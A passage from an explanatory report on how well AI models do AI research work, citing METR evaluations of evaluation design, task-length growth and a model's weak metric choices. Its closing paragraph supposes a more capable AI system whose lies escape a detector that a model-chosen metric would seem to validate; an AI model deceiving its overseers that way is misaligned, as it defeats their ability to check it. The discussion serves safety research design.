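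Faulty pairs also make the models look slightly worse than they are. If 14% of pairs have no clear answer, a judge who got all the others right and chose arbitrarily but consistently on these would score about 93%. How well people would score is unknown, because the checkers knew that each pair contained a damaged plan and saw the differences highlighted.

### Designing evaluations and choosing experiments

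Designing an evaluation is harder in one respect than judging somebody else's plan, because the designer has to decide what to measure. For its November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored the results.

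*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Press accounts were bleaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal adds that none was good enough for METR to use. Perhaps a design could clear METR's bar and still need too much work to adopt. Either way, by METR's wording, the model was close to the threshold and clearly better than those of a year earlier.

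Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. METR had only a few tasks of this kind, too few to predict well how fast models will improve. In the same update, METR found that the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take people, was still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best models could finish work that takes a person about a week. Most of that evidence comes from tasks where a computer can check the result.

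In an earlier evaluation, in June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated before could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These choices matter because a researcher who picks the wrong measure can learn little even if they do the rest of the project flawlessly. METR describes the poor choices as an observation from one task, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would do the same elsewhere.

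A model's bad choices are easier to correct when someone else has already settled how to measure success. An unpromising experiment produces a poor score, which the model can use to choose the next experiment. A model that picks an unpromising safety proposal gets no such feedback, and neither does the researcher whose preference serves as the answer key in TASTE.

A safety team with a measure it trusts, such as how many planted lies a detector catches, could let a model choose the experiments and step in if the number stopped improving. Letting the model decide that catching planted lies is the right measure would be riskier, because the score could rise steadily even if the detector couldn't catch the lies of a more capable system.
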